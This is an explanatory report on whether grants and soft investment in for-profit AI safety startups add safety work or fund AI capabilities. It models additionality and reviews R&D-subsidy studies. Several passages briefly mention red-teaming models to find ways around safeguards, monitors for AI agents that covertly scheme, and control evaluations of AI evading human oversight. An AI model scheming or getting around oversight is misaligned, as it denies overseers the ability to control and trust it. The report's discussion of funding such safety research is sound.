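# Do subsidies to for-profit AI safety startups add safety work or fund AI capabilities?

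## What AI safety startups are and who subsidizes them

An AI safety startup is a young for-profit company that presents reducing the risks of AI as its purpose or product. Some test AI models for dangerous behaviour before release, some build software that monitors AI systems in use, and others research how to keep AI systems under human control. A number of them are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. Like other startups, AI safety startups get their money from customers and investors. Philanthropists, governments and mission-driven investors also fund them, often on easier terms, in the hope of making AI safer.

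People in the field disagree about what these subsidies achieve. The money may pay for safety work that nobody would otherwise have done, replace money the startup would have spent anyway, or help build a company that ends up making AI systems more capable.

### What the companies sell

Alice, an Israeli company formerly known as ActiveFence, sells model testing. Before an AI developer releases a model, Alice's researchers attack it with malicious prompts and tasks to find ways around its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Cohere among the developers Alice works with. Alice also sells to businesses that use the models and want to find data leaks or breaches of their own rules.

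Other firms monitor AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for instance, lists Apollo Research for a project to build "black box" monitors for scheming. An agent schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a black-box monitor looks for signs of this in the agent's visible behaviour, without access to the model's internals. Interpretability companies instead try to read those internals. Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, is one of the investments in Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025), a report on a venture fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic.

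Security companies protect the models and the machines that run them. TamperSec, which went through a London incubation programme run by Catalyze Impact, is developing a box that fits around existing AI servers. If someone tampers with the hardware, the box deletes a secret key that the hardware needs to prove its integrity. The founder wants governments to be able to rely on such chips to check each other's compliance with AI treaties. Insurers can promote safety indirectly. If they offer better terms for safer models, developers and users have a financial reason to care about safety. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, lists safety-linked insurance among the products founders could build.

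Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also began with a safety mission and was once a safety startup by the definition above. But its business is training and selling frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. Its customers pay for capabilities, while the customers of Alice or TamperSec pay for protection. The two kinds of company therefore need to be considered separately, even though the same people have financed both. According to the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic, also invested. All three also fund AI safety as philanthropists. Frontier developers themselves buy from safety startups, invest in them and, through an industry fund, donate to them.

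### Five terms

*Safety work* is research or engineering whose main effect is to lower the chance or the harm of AI systems behaving dangerously or of people misusing them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical safety research, including control evaluations, which are stress tests of whether AI systems with aims of their own could get around human oversight. *Capabilities work* is research or engineering whose main effect is to let AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Both definitions depend on the work's effects, so a founder's sincere intention to make AI safer does not determine which kind of work the company does.

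A *subsidy* is money on better terms than the market offers. A grant is the clearest case, since the giver asks for no repayment and no shares. Prizes, guaranteed purchases and soft equity (investment on terms that a purely commercial investor would refuse) can also be subsidies.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the subsidy, and *additionality* is the part of an activity that would not have happened without it. If a company would have spent $1 million on safety work without a grant and spends $1.3 million with one, the additionality is $300,000, whatever the size of the grant. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so a list of funded projects cannot show how much safety work a funder has added.

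### The payers and their terms

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited applicants from industry, but offered companies only restricted grants, which pay for a specified project. Open Philanthropy expected these to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons", and reserved general support, which an organization can spend as it likes, for nonprofits. The call stayed open to industry under the funder's new name until January 2026, when staff switched to seeking out projects themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.

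Coefficient has since made companies a larger part of its plans. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a charitable funding platform, covers a policy that Coefficient published in October 2026. Coefficient and its partner Good Ventures now invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that no financial interest influences their AI policy funding. They still fund mainly through grants, but the malaria charity reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Even when the shares are given away, an investment is a subsidy only if the company got a better price or easier conditions than other investors would have offered.

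The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds funded by Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz. Charities can apply, and so can companies that are already incorporated and have a bank account. SFF decides case by case whether to invest in a company or give it a grant that leaves the founders' ownership unchanged. It funds companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and may fund companies elsewhere under stricter conditions. Grantees must by default release the resulting intellectual property under open licences, but SFF makes exceptions where publication could defeat the purpose of the work, as with designs for detecting tampering.

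AI developers pay for some safety grants through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes an initiative of more than $10 million, started in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four developers, has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the first administrator announced that it was closing. In December 2025, the Forum announced grants totaling a little over $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The recipients include universities, nonprofits and companies such as Faculty AI, which is automating red-teaming for biosecurity risks. The developers are also potential buyers of this work, so they might have paid for some of it out of their ordinary budgets.

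Soft equity is harder to recognize. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. According to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, the fund invests $100,000 through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), a contract that turns into shares when the company next sells stock at a set price. The valuation is capped at $10 million, so the money buys roughly 1 percent of the company, or more if the company turns out to be worth less than the cap. Those terms are not obviously a gift, so if there is a subsidy, it lies in Ralston's weekly advice and in a willingness to back founders whom other investors would turn down. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston hopes to fund alignment and interpretability tools, but also "superhuman forecasting tools" and aids for negotiating trade deals, which might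 equally fit the definition of capabilities work.

The same doubt applies to Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance, meaning technology that checks whether AI systems are secure and reliable. DNV, a company with a long history of setting standards in safety-critical industries, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund for its own strategic reasons and has not said it will accept a lower return. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that makes both grants and investments, is closer to philanthropy. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists stakes from Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among its past holdings.

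Incubators give founders training, contacts and sometimes cash. Four of them show how much the terms vary:

- Seldon Labs, itself a PBC, runs an accelerator in San Francisco for AI security and assurance companies and invests in them at the start. Its Seldon Lab demo day in April 2026 presented six teams, with products that included cyber defence and the monitoring of AI systems.
- 5050, a programme of the venture firm Fifty Years, takes no equity and charges no fees. In Britain it has a government backer, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
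- Catalyze Impact took 11 young organizations through its winter 2024/25 programme and let founders choose between a charity and a company. At least three chose a company.
- Surplus, which Manifund helped to launch in 2026, offers seed funding and a three-month programme to software startups that aim at a public benefit.

Two of these programmes have made claims about what would have happened without them. In ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*, Fifty Years' UK lead credits ARIA with bringing 5050 to Britain about five years sooner than would otherwise have been possible. The first two British cohorts founded 26 companies, which have raised more than £7.75 million, but the companies work in robotics, biology and other fields, and AI safety is only one track.

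While raising money on Manifund, Seldon Labs reported that the companies in its first batch had together raised more than $10 million. A commenter asked about Seldon's counterfactual impact. Esben Kran, one of the founders, replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6 percent of the total. He also credited Seldon with the success of one company's whole funding round but didn't give its size, so the true share may be much higher. He said Seldon had also helped companies re-incorporate as public benefit corporations. These are the applicant's own estimates, and they don't show how much safety work the companies did with the money.

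### How much money there is

Manifund's estimates, last updated on 1 November 2026, show philanthropic funding for AI safety growing about threefold in a year.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
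| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit that pools donors' money | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | Organizer of grant rounds | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Organizer of grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
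| Five smaller funders | Includes Manifund and BlueDot Impact | about $17M | about $53M |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, but these totals are less certain than they look. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, though it doubts that this changes the overall picture. Some of the 2026 figures also cover more than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general. Macroscopic's "up to $100M", from its job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, covers both grants and investments, for causes that include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by the start of November.

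Manifund does not say how much of the total goes to companies. The individual payments that are public look small: $100,000 per company from the Safe AI Fund, $53,000 from SFF to Seldon, and an average of under $500,000 in the AI Safety Fund's latest cohort. Coefficient's planned investments would be considerably larger.

Commercial investors already work on a larger scale. In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital, more than twice what SFF expects to distribute from that year's main round. Dina reports that the company has now raised a total of $280 million. Its chief executive valued it at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million. None of the investors Dina names is a philanthropic funder. So at least some model testing attracts capital without subsidy, and a donor who backs another testing company needs a reason to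 think it will do work that Alice's customers are not already paying for.

### Two views of the for-profit route

Supporters of startups argue that companies bring capital and distribution that charities lack. BlueDot Impact, which runs an incubator week for founders and so has a stake in the question, puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. A company can offer its staff shares, learn from its sales whether anyone wants the product, and reach the many businesses that use AI but never read safety research. Supporters also argue that the market would not have filled every gap without help. For example, online payments existed from the 1990s, but Stripe didn't offer developers its much simpler tools until 2010. *The case for AGI safety products*, by a member of Apollo Research, makes the more limited claim that *some* tools both improve safety and earn a profit. *How profits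 can drive AI safety*, an opinion piece in Transformer, leaves the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, to public investment and international cooperation. BlueDot says openly that its own argument depends on companies adding people and resources to the field, not just hiring them away from nonprofits.

Sceptics reply that profit pulls companies towards capabilities, because customers will often pay more for a more capable system than for a safer one. BlueDot concedes that many startups with a strong safety thesis will drift into "pure capabilities work" or neighbouring markets, and Seldon lists drift among the most likely ways its programme could fail. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder recalls hearing critics dismiss automated research as capabilities work under another name. Anthropic is the usual example. A participant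 in the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety needs startups* calls it the strongest one, a company that started out explicitly for safety and is "now clearly accelerating the frontier", but knows of too few other cases to call this a pattern. It is also hard to generalize from Anthropic because its business is building frontier models, and a firm that sells tests or tamper-proof boxes has different customers.

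## How to calculate the safety work a subsidy adds

A grant can lead a for-profit startup to do more safety work and more capabilities work, so supporters and sceptics of such grants can both be right. To find out what the grant bought, a donor has to compare the firm's budget with what it would have been without the grant, and then look at what the grant changed outside the firm.

### Inside the firm

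Let R₀ be what the firm would spend over some period without the subsidy, and R₁ what it spends with the subsidy, including the subsidy itself. The firm's *safety share*, the fraction of its spending that goes to safety work, is s₀ without the subsidy and s₁ with it. The capabilities shares are k₀ and k₁. The two kinds of work need not add up to the whole budget, because firms also pay for sales staff, rent and accountants. The safety work added inside the firm is

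s₁R₁ − s₀R₀ = s₀(R₁ − R₀) + (s₁ − s₀)R₁

On the right, s₀(R₁ − R₀) is the effect of spending more with the old mix of work, and (s₁ − s₀)R₁ is the effect of changing the mix. Replacing s with k gives the same split for capabilities.

In an invented example, a firm would spend $2.0 million in a year without a subsidy, 60 percent of it on safety and 20 percent on capabilities. After a donor gives it $1 million, the firm spends $2.6 million in total, so its own contribution falls from $2.0 million to $1.6 million. It also hires engineers to make its product more useful to customers, and the shares move to 55 percent for safety and 28 percent for capabilities.

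| | Without grant | With grant | Change | Due to more spending | Due to changed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | $1.20M | $1.43M | +$0.23M | +$0.36M | −$0.13M |
| Capabilities work | $0.40M | $0.73M | +$0.33M | +$0.12M | +$0.21M |
| Everything else | $0.40M | $0.44M | +$0.04M | +$0.12M | −$0.08M |

Each dollar of the grant added 23 cents of safety work, 33 cents of capabilities work and 4 cents of everything else. The remaining 40 cents replaced the firm's own money. If the firm's spending shares had not changed, the grant would have added $360,000 of safety work and $120,000 of capabilities work. A donor who applied the firm's 55 percent safety share to the grant would record $550,000 of safety work, more than twice what the grant added.

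Safety work grew here because the budget grew by a larger factor than safety's share fell. The gain disappears when s₁ drops to s₀R₀/R₁, which is about 46 percent in this case. Below that, the firm does less safety work with the grant than it would have without it.

The result also depends on the period it covers. If the firm keeps its unspent $400,000 and spends it the following year in the new mix, it will do another $220,000 of safety work and $112,000 of capabilities work. If its founders instead raised $400,000 less from investors, the firm never receives that money.

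Economists have studied how subsidies change the amount firms spend on research far more than how they change the kind of research firms do. *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* (Zúñiga-Vicente, Alonso-Borrego and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 77 studies, about 60 percent of which found that subsidies add to firms' own research spending. It lists the composition of that research among the questions that nobody had examined in depth. One exception is Link's 1982 study of 275 American manufacturers, which found that government funding was associated with higher private R&D spending overall and more development work, but less privately funded basic research. A safety startup could follow the same pattern, doing less of the research the donor cares about even as its research budget grows.

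Measuring the shares is hard even for a company that wants to publish them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their computing power, or compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of 6% for 13 to 20 July. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. Compute is also a poor measure of spending. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic itself cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

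For a startup, small errors in the shares can greatly distort the result. If the invented firm overstates s₁ by five percentage points, its apparent safety gain rises by $130,000, more than half the true gain. If it overstates both s₀ and s₁ by five points, the error is only $30,000. Consistent bookkeeping therefore helps a donor more than a perfect definition of safety work, although s₀ is still an estimate because it is counterfactual.

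### If the firm would not exist without the grant

If the firm would never have started without the grant, R₀ is zero and all the firm's work counts as added. With the same $2.6 million budget and the same final shares, the grant then adds $1.43 million of safety work and $0.73 million of capabilities work. The safety figure is six times as large as before, so the result depends heavily on whether the firm would have started without the grant.

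The firm in the example still needs $1.6 million from investors or customers. If it needed both that money and the grant to start, the donor and the investors or customers can each truthfully say that the $1.43 million of safety work depended on them, but adding up their claims would count the work twice. The donor may also not know whether the firm would have started without the grant. If there was an even chance that it would have started anyway with its $2.0 million budget, the expected safety work without the grant is half of $1.2 million, or $0.6 million, and the expected addition falls to $0.83 million.

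Evidence from ordinary R&D gives some reason not to assume that R₀ = 0 just because a founder says the grant made the company possible. Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen estimated an economic model from Finnish project data and found that how much R&D firms did was important, not whether they did any. This doesn't rule out R₀ = 0 for a safety startup with no product and no savings, which is in a weaker position than many of those firms.

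### Outside the firm

Let L be the safety work that other organizations lose because of the subsidy, for instance when the startup hires a researcher from a nonprofit. Let C be the extra capabilities work elsewhere, including any *capability spillover*, an increase in AI capabilities caused by work done for safety. A developer might, for example, use a startup's monitoring method to build a better product. The full account is then

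net safety = (s₁R₁ − s₀R₀) − L

net capabilities = (k₁R₁ − k₀R₀) + C

If L is $0.10 million in the example and C is worth $0.05 million of capabilities work, the grant now adds $0.13 million of safety work and $0.38 million of capabilities work. C can also be negative, because a startup that hires engineers away from a frontier developer may slow that developer down a little.

### Weighing safety against capabilities

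Whether adding $0.23 million of safety work justifies adding $0.33 million of capabilities work depends on how much each changes the danger. Let *w* be the harm done by a dollar of capabilities work divided by the good done by a dollar of safety work. The grant's value, in dollars of safety work, is net safety work minus *w* times net capabilities work. The table leaves out effects elsewhere.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
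|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firm, changed mix | $0.23M | $0.15M | $0 | −$0.10M | −$0.43M |
| Existing firm, unchanged mix | $0.36M | $0.33M | $0.28M | $0.24M | $0.12M |
| Firm that needed the grant to exist | $1.43M | $1.25M | $0.92M | $0.70M | −$0.03M |

For the existing firm with the changed mix, the grant's value becomes negative when *w* exceeds 0.7. Including the invented figures for losses and spillovers elsewhere lowers that threshold to about 0.34. Even a positive value doesn't show that the grant is a good use of $1 million, because a nonprofit might have done more with the money.

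Capabilities work can do harm by reducing the time available for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. But slower development also means people live longer with each generation of imperfect systems, any of which might cause a disaster. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says greater capabilities have mixed overall effects on safety, and recommends that safety researchers try to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities.

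Gan's model gives rough values for *w*. A frontier developer in the model divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and can take compute for extra safety research from either of the other two. The safety research is the same in both cases, but taking the compute from capabilities research also slows capabilities progress. In Gan's main scenario, this reduces the danger 1.25 times as much as taking the compute from customers. The extra quarter comes from the slowdown, which implies a *w* of about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.13 when customers give up very little for safety, and 0.69 when they give up a great deal. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, *w* becomes slightly negative, because researchers learn too little in the additional time to outweigh the longer exposure.

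These figures come from a scenario with assumed risks and describe shares of compute at a frontier developer. A startup's capabilities work may matter much less. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so $0.33 million spent on making a monitoring product faster will hardly advance frontier capabilities. But a cheap training method that every large developer copies could do far more harm than its cost suggests. The donor has to choose *w* based on the kind of capabilities work the firm is likely to do.

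Judging a grant only by whether it raises the field's ratio of safety to capabilities work is a lenient test. If Anthropic's 6 percent were typical of the field and all other research counted as capabilities work, the field would do about 6 cents of safety work for every dollar of capabilities work. Any grant that adds more than 6 cents of safety work per dollar of capabilities work would then raise the ratio. The invented firm adds about 70 cents and passes easily, even though a donor with a *w* of 1 would conclude that the grant did harm.

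### Why safety research might need a subsidy

A subsidy is most likely to add safety work where firms would otherwise do too little of it. One cause is that AI can harm people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate images, which harm the victims rather than the company behind the AI system. Customers pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Bad legal advice from a chatbot damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for safety training. The developer may still invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

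Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which developers have less incentive to prevent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers compete to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because customers notice them, but that guarding against a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably give them an advantage. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority, though neither shows how large the shortfall is.

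Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate how much society as a whole should spend. The baseline assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, with the critical moment ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. At the usual American valuation of $10 million per life, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, and in 65 percent of them the best level is at least 1 percent. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026. But in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk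 is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Jones's result supports a much larger budget if the spending works, and a donor still has to establish that for each grant.

Another reason for subsidies is that other firms can use research results without paying for them. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes a Finnish study in which firms captured roughly 60 percent of the returns. At that rate, a project that costs $1 million and creates $1.5 million of value earns the firm only $900,000, so the firm won't do it without a subsidy. Trout expects the problem to be serious for exploratory safety research, which has high initial costs and produces knowledge that rivals can copy. Developers have more reason to refine established methods that also improve their products. The same argument applies to capabilities research, and would justify subsidizing both if capabilities did no harm.

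Startups may also lack finance because investors can't judge whether risky research will succeed. The Finnish evidence on this is divided. Fornaro reports a 2005 study in which subsidies helped firms with poor access to capital do more R&D and grow faster, while Takalo and colleagues conclude that financial obstacles don't matter much. A startup that has no product and studies how to control future AI systems has a better claim to need a grant than an established model-testing company like Alice, provided that investors turned it down because the research was hard to judge or sell, not because the idea was poor.

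## Whether grants replace money that firms would have spent anyway

Economists call it *crowding out* when a subsidy replaces money that would have been spent anyway. In the invented example above, 40 cents of each grant dollar did this. Economists have measured crowding out in ordinary R&D programmes for decades. None of the studies below covers AI safety startups, but they give a donor some idea of how much a grant is likely to raise a firm's total spending.

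A firm that would spend $2.0 million without a grant and receives $1 million could respond in any of these ways:

| Result | Firm's own spending | Total spending | Rise in total per dollar of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crowding out | $1.0M | $2.0M | $0 |
| Partial crowding out | $1.6M | $2.6M | $0.60 |
| No crowding out | $2.0M | $3.0M | $1.00 |
| Crowding in | $2.3M | $3.3M | $1.30 |

"No crowding out" means that total R&D rises by about the amount of the grant. This can be easy to miss because many economists use "additionality" only for crowding in, where the firm also spends more of its own money. Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, say that a subsidy has "no effect" if it is added to unchanged private spending. A donor would be pleased with that result, since each dollar given has paid for a dollar of extra research.

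Many studies of R&D subsidies can rule out full crowding out but not partial crowding out, because they measure only total R&D. A firm's total R&D can rise with a grant even if part of the grant replaces money the firm would have spent anyway. Half of the recent European studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of R&D subsidies during the crisis* (Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini, 2016) had this limitation, because the researchers didn't know how much money each firm had received. The paper itself used data on both total and private R&D for manufacturers in five large European countries from 2007 to 2009. Subsidized firms did more R&D relative to their sales than similar unsubsidized firms, but they did not spend more of their own money on it.

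### Finding a fair comparison

The simplest test, comparing firms that received grants with firms that did not, is misleading because firms choose whether to apply and the funder picks the applicants it likes best. If a startup with an excellent team wins a grant and spends $3 million on research, while a weaker startup is turned down and spends $1 million, most of the $2 million gap might have existed without the grant.

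*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that American small-business grants had no detectable effect on employment after accounting for larger companies being more likely to win them. Before that adjustment, the programme looked successful because companies with more awards later had more employees.

Researchers use *matching* to make the comparison fairer by pairing each funded firm with similar unfunded firms. They usually match on characteristics such as size, age and industry, or on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics gets a grant. Matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record. Two startups may have the same age and headcount, while one has a much better idea and would attract more money with or without a grant. Bajgar and Srholec (2023), in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D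 Effective?*, warn that most research on R&D subsidies relies on such methods and may be strongly biased.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in funded firms' spending with the change in similar unfunded firms' spending. If a funded startup raises its research spending from $1.0 million to $1.8 million while a similar unfunded startup goes from $0.7 million to $1.2 million, their spending grows by $0.8 million and $0.5 million, so the estimated effect of the grant is $0.3 million. Comparing only their final-year spending would give $0.6 million, because it would include the $0.3 million gap that existed before the grant. The method removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but it doesn't correct for the funded startup having applied because it was about to expand anyway.

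*Regression discontinuity* compares applicants who scored just above and just below the funder's cutoff. If every proposal with at least 75 points gets a grant, proposals with 74 and 76 points are probably almost equally good, so a jump in spending at 75 points is good evidence that the grants caused it. But the estimate applies to firms near the cutoff and may not hold for an applicant with 98 points, which may have had several other funding offers. The method also needs many applicants, and the AI Safety Fund made 11 grants in its December 2025 cohort, far too few for a reliable comparison.

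### The American and Israeli programmes

The most discouraging well-known result comes from Wallsten's study of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which requires large federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small companies. Wallsten needed a factor that affected a company's chance of winning an award but was unrelated to its research plans, so he used the size of the SBIR budgets at the agencies that could fund each company. The agencies had to spend these budgets, so companies eligible for larger ones won more.

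Wallsten found in *The R&D Boondoggle* that each award, worth about $500,000, was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own R&D, which is roughly dollar-for-dollar replacement. Wallsten attributes this to the programme telling its managers to choose proposals with technical merit and commercial potential, the same criteria a private investor would use.

The result is uncertain. Wallsten had a sample of 513 companies, but only publicly traded ones had to disclose their R&D, so this estimate rests on 81 observations. His figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about $80,000 per award to a fall of about $980,000. The data are therefore also consistent with grants replacing company spending worth only a small part of the award. Hottenrott and Lopes-Bento, in *(International) R&D Collaboration and SMEs*, add that Wallsten could not rule out that the grants had let companies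 keep up research they would otherwise have cut. Publicly traded companies also have sources of money that a new safety startup lacks.

In Israel's R&D subsidy programme, the government usually paid half the budget of an approved project and the firm paid the rest. If the project succeeded commercially, the firm repaid the grant through royalties. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2002) found that small manufacturers spent 11 extra shekels of their own on R&D for each shekel of subsidy. Large firms appeared to cut their own R&D, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Because most of the money went to large firms, each shekel of subsidy added an average of only 0.23 shekels of private R&D, which was also not statistically significant.

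The figure of 11 is hard to take literally. The matching rule required only one shekel from the firm for each shekel of grant, so the other ten would have to come from further projects that the grant made possible. The estimates also changed a good deal as the work went on. In Lach's July 2000 draft, the estimated average gain in private R&D was 41 cents per dollar.

The draft is still useful for its account of what can happen inside a firm. If a funder pays half the cost of a $1 million project that the firm would not have done otherwise, the firm's own spending rises by $500,000. If the firm would have done the project anyway, its own spending falls by $500,000. If a programme supports equal numbers of both kinds of project, these changes cancel out and total R&D rises by exactly the amount of the grants. An economist would then report no crowding out, even though half the grants paid for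 projects that firms would have done anyway.

A grant can also change a firm's other projects. It may pay for a laboratory that makes further research cheaper, or free up cash for a project the firm couldn't afford. But a firm with too few engineers may stop another project to staff the funded one. Lach considered this a real possibility in Israel, where some high-tech fields were seriously short of scientists and engineers.

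### Evidence from funding cutoffs

More recent studies with better comparisons also find a difference between small and large firms. In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, Bronzini and Iachini (2014) studied a programme in northern Italy that funded every project scoring above a cutoff. Across all firms near the cutoff, the subsidy produced no significant increase in investment. Small firms raised their investment by about as much as they received, while larger firms did not. For small firms, then, the subsidy neither replaced their own spending nor led them to spend more of their own money. Bronzini and Iachini measured investment in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about research.

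Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, used actual R&D data to compare applicants on either side of the cutoff in a large Czech national programme. In firms with fewer than 250 employees, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional R&D, more than the grant alone could pay for. In large firms, the subsidy replaced private R&D money. The gains in the smaller firms lasted after the projects ended, possibly because the same agency gave them further subsidies. Bajgar and Srholec found no increase in patents or long-term sales, so it is less clear what the additional research achieved.

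Their earlier report gives several reasons why smaller firms might respond more. Small firms have more trouble borrowing or raising money for research. A large firm has many projects under way and can easily submit one it intends to do anyway. Winning a competitive grant may also reassure investors who know little about a small firm. The 2025 paper finds that financing constraints explain an important part of the difference. But the median firm in the Czech programme was 19 years old, so "small" here doesn't mean new.

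By contrast, Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016) found in *Additionality or crowding-out?* that subsidies to French firms either did not increase the firms' own R&D spending or partly replaced it. They combined matching with difference-in-differences on data from 1993 to 2009. Replacement was greater in firms with fewer than 100 workers, and generally greater when firms could also claim R&D tax credits. The data leave out manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees, so the result may not hold for firms as small as many safety startups. It is still evidence against assuming that subsidies never replace private money in small firms.

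A few studies look directly at startups, mostly in Italy. *The impact of public incentives on the birth of innovative start-ups* (Albanese and Bronzini) examines a programme in Lazio, the region around Rome, that paid researchers and young graduates to create innovative firms. Nearly all the funded projects became firms, but so did about half of the similar projects that received nothing. If safety startups were like these, a founder's claim that the company would not exist without the grant would be true about half the time, which happens to match the odds in the invented example above.

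For startups that already exist, the results are mixed:

- Koenig, Borgomeo and Miotto, in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Subsidies on High-Tech Start-Ups*, used the cutoff in a 2009 Italian programme and followed the applicants for more than ten years. The winners built up substantially more intangible assets, a category that includes some software and research spending, and performed better for years. They did not produce more patents.
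- Veronico (2026), in *Bridging the gap in innovation*, studied small and medium firms in Puglia, in southern Italy. Subsidized firms invested more in intangible assets, hired more workers and were more likely to survive than similar unsubsidized firms, but were no more productive.
- *Spurring Subsidy Entrepreneurs* covers startup programmes run by Italian regional governments. The subsidies had no detectable effect on a wide range of company outcomes, but they did make the startups more likely to get further subsidies.

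The first two results are evidence that grants can change what young firms do. But they don't show how much a firm's own spending changes for each euro of grant, which a donor would need to know to calculate crowding out.

### The average across studies

Because results vary so much between programmes, economists also pool studies. In *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh (2016) analysed 52 studies published since 2000. They rejected the hypothesis that subsidies crowd out firms' own R&D spending, but found no evidence that subsidies substantially increase it. A dollar of subsidy typically bought about a dollar of additional research.

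Dimos, Pugh and three other economists repeated the exercise with 347 estimates from 25 studies of subsidies. Only 29 showed significant crowding out. But the published record is probably too favourable, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. A small study needs to find a large effect to reach significance, so if the least precise studies report the largest effects, other small studies with disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. To correct for this, the economists estimated how the reported effect changes with a study's margin of error and calculated what a perfectly precise study would find. After the correction, an additional dollar of subsidy brought about 7.5 cents of extra private R&D, so total R&D rose by about $1.075.

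Dimos and colleagues report that many of the studies behind this average are too small to detect modest effects reliably. Some of the results they count as "no effect" could therefore come from firms that cut their own spending by 20 or 30 percent of the grant, or from firms that raised it by as much.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose the invented firm receives its $1 million grant and always spends 60 percent of its budget on safety.

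| Estimate | Rise in total spending per dollar of grant | Safety work added by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wallsten, listed American companies | about $0 | about $0 |
| Bronzini and Iachini, small Italian firms | about $1.00 | $0.60M |
| Dimos and colleagues, average across studies | $1.075 | $0.65M |
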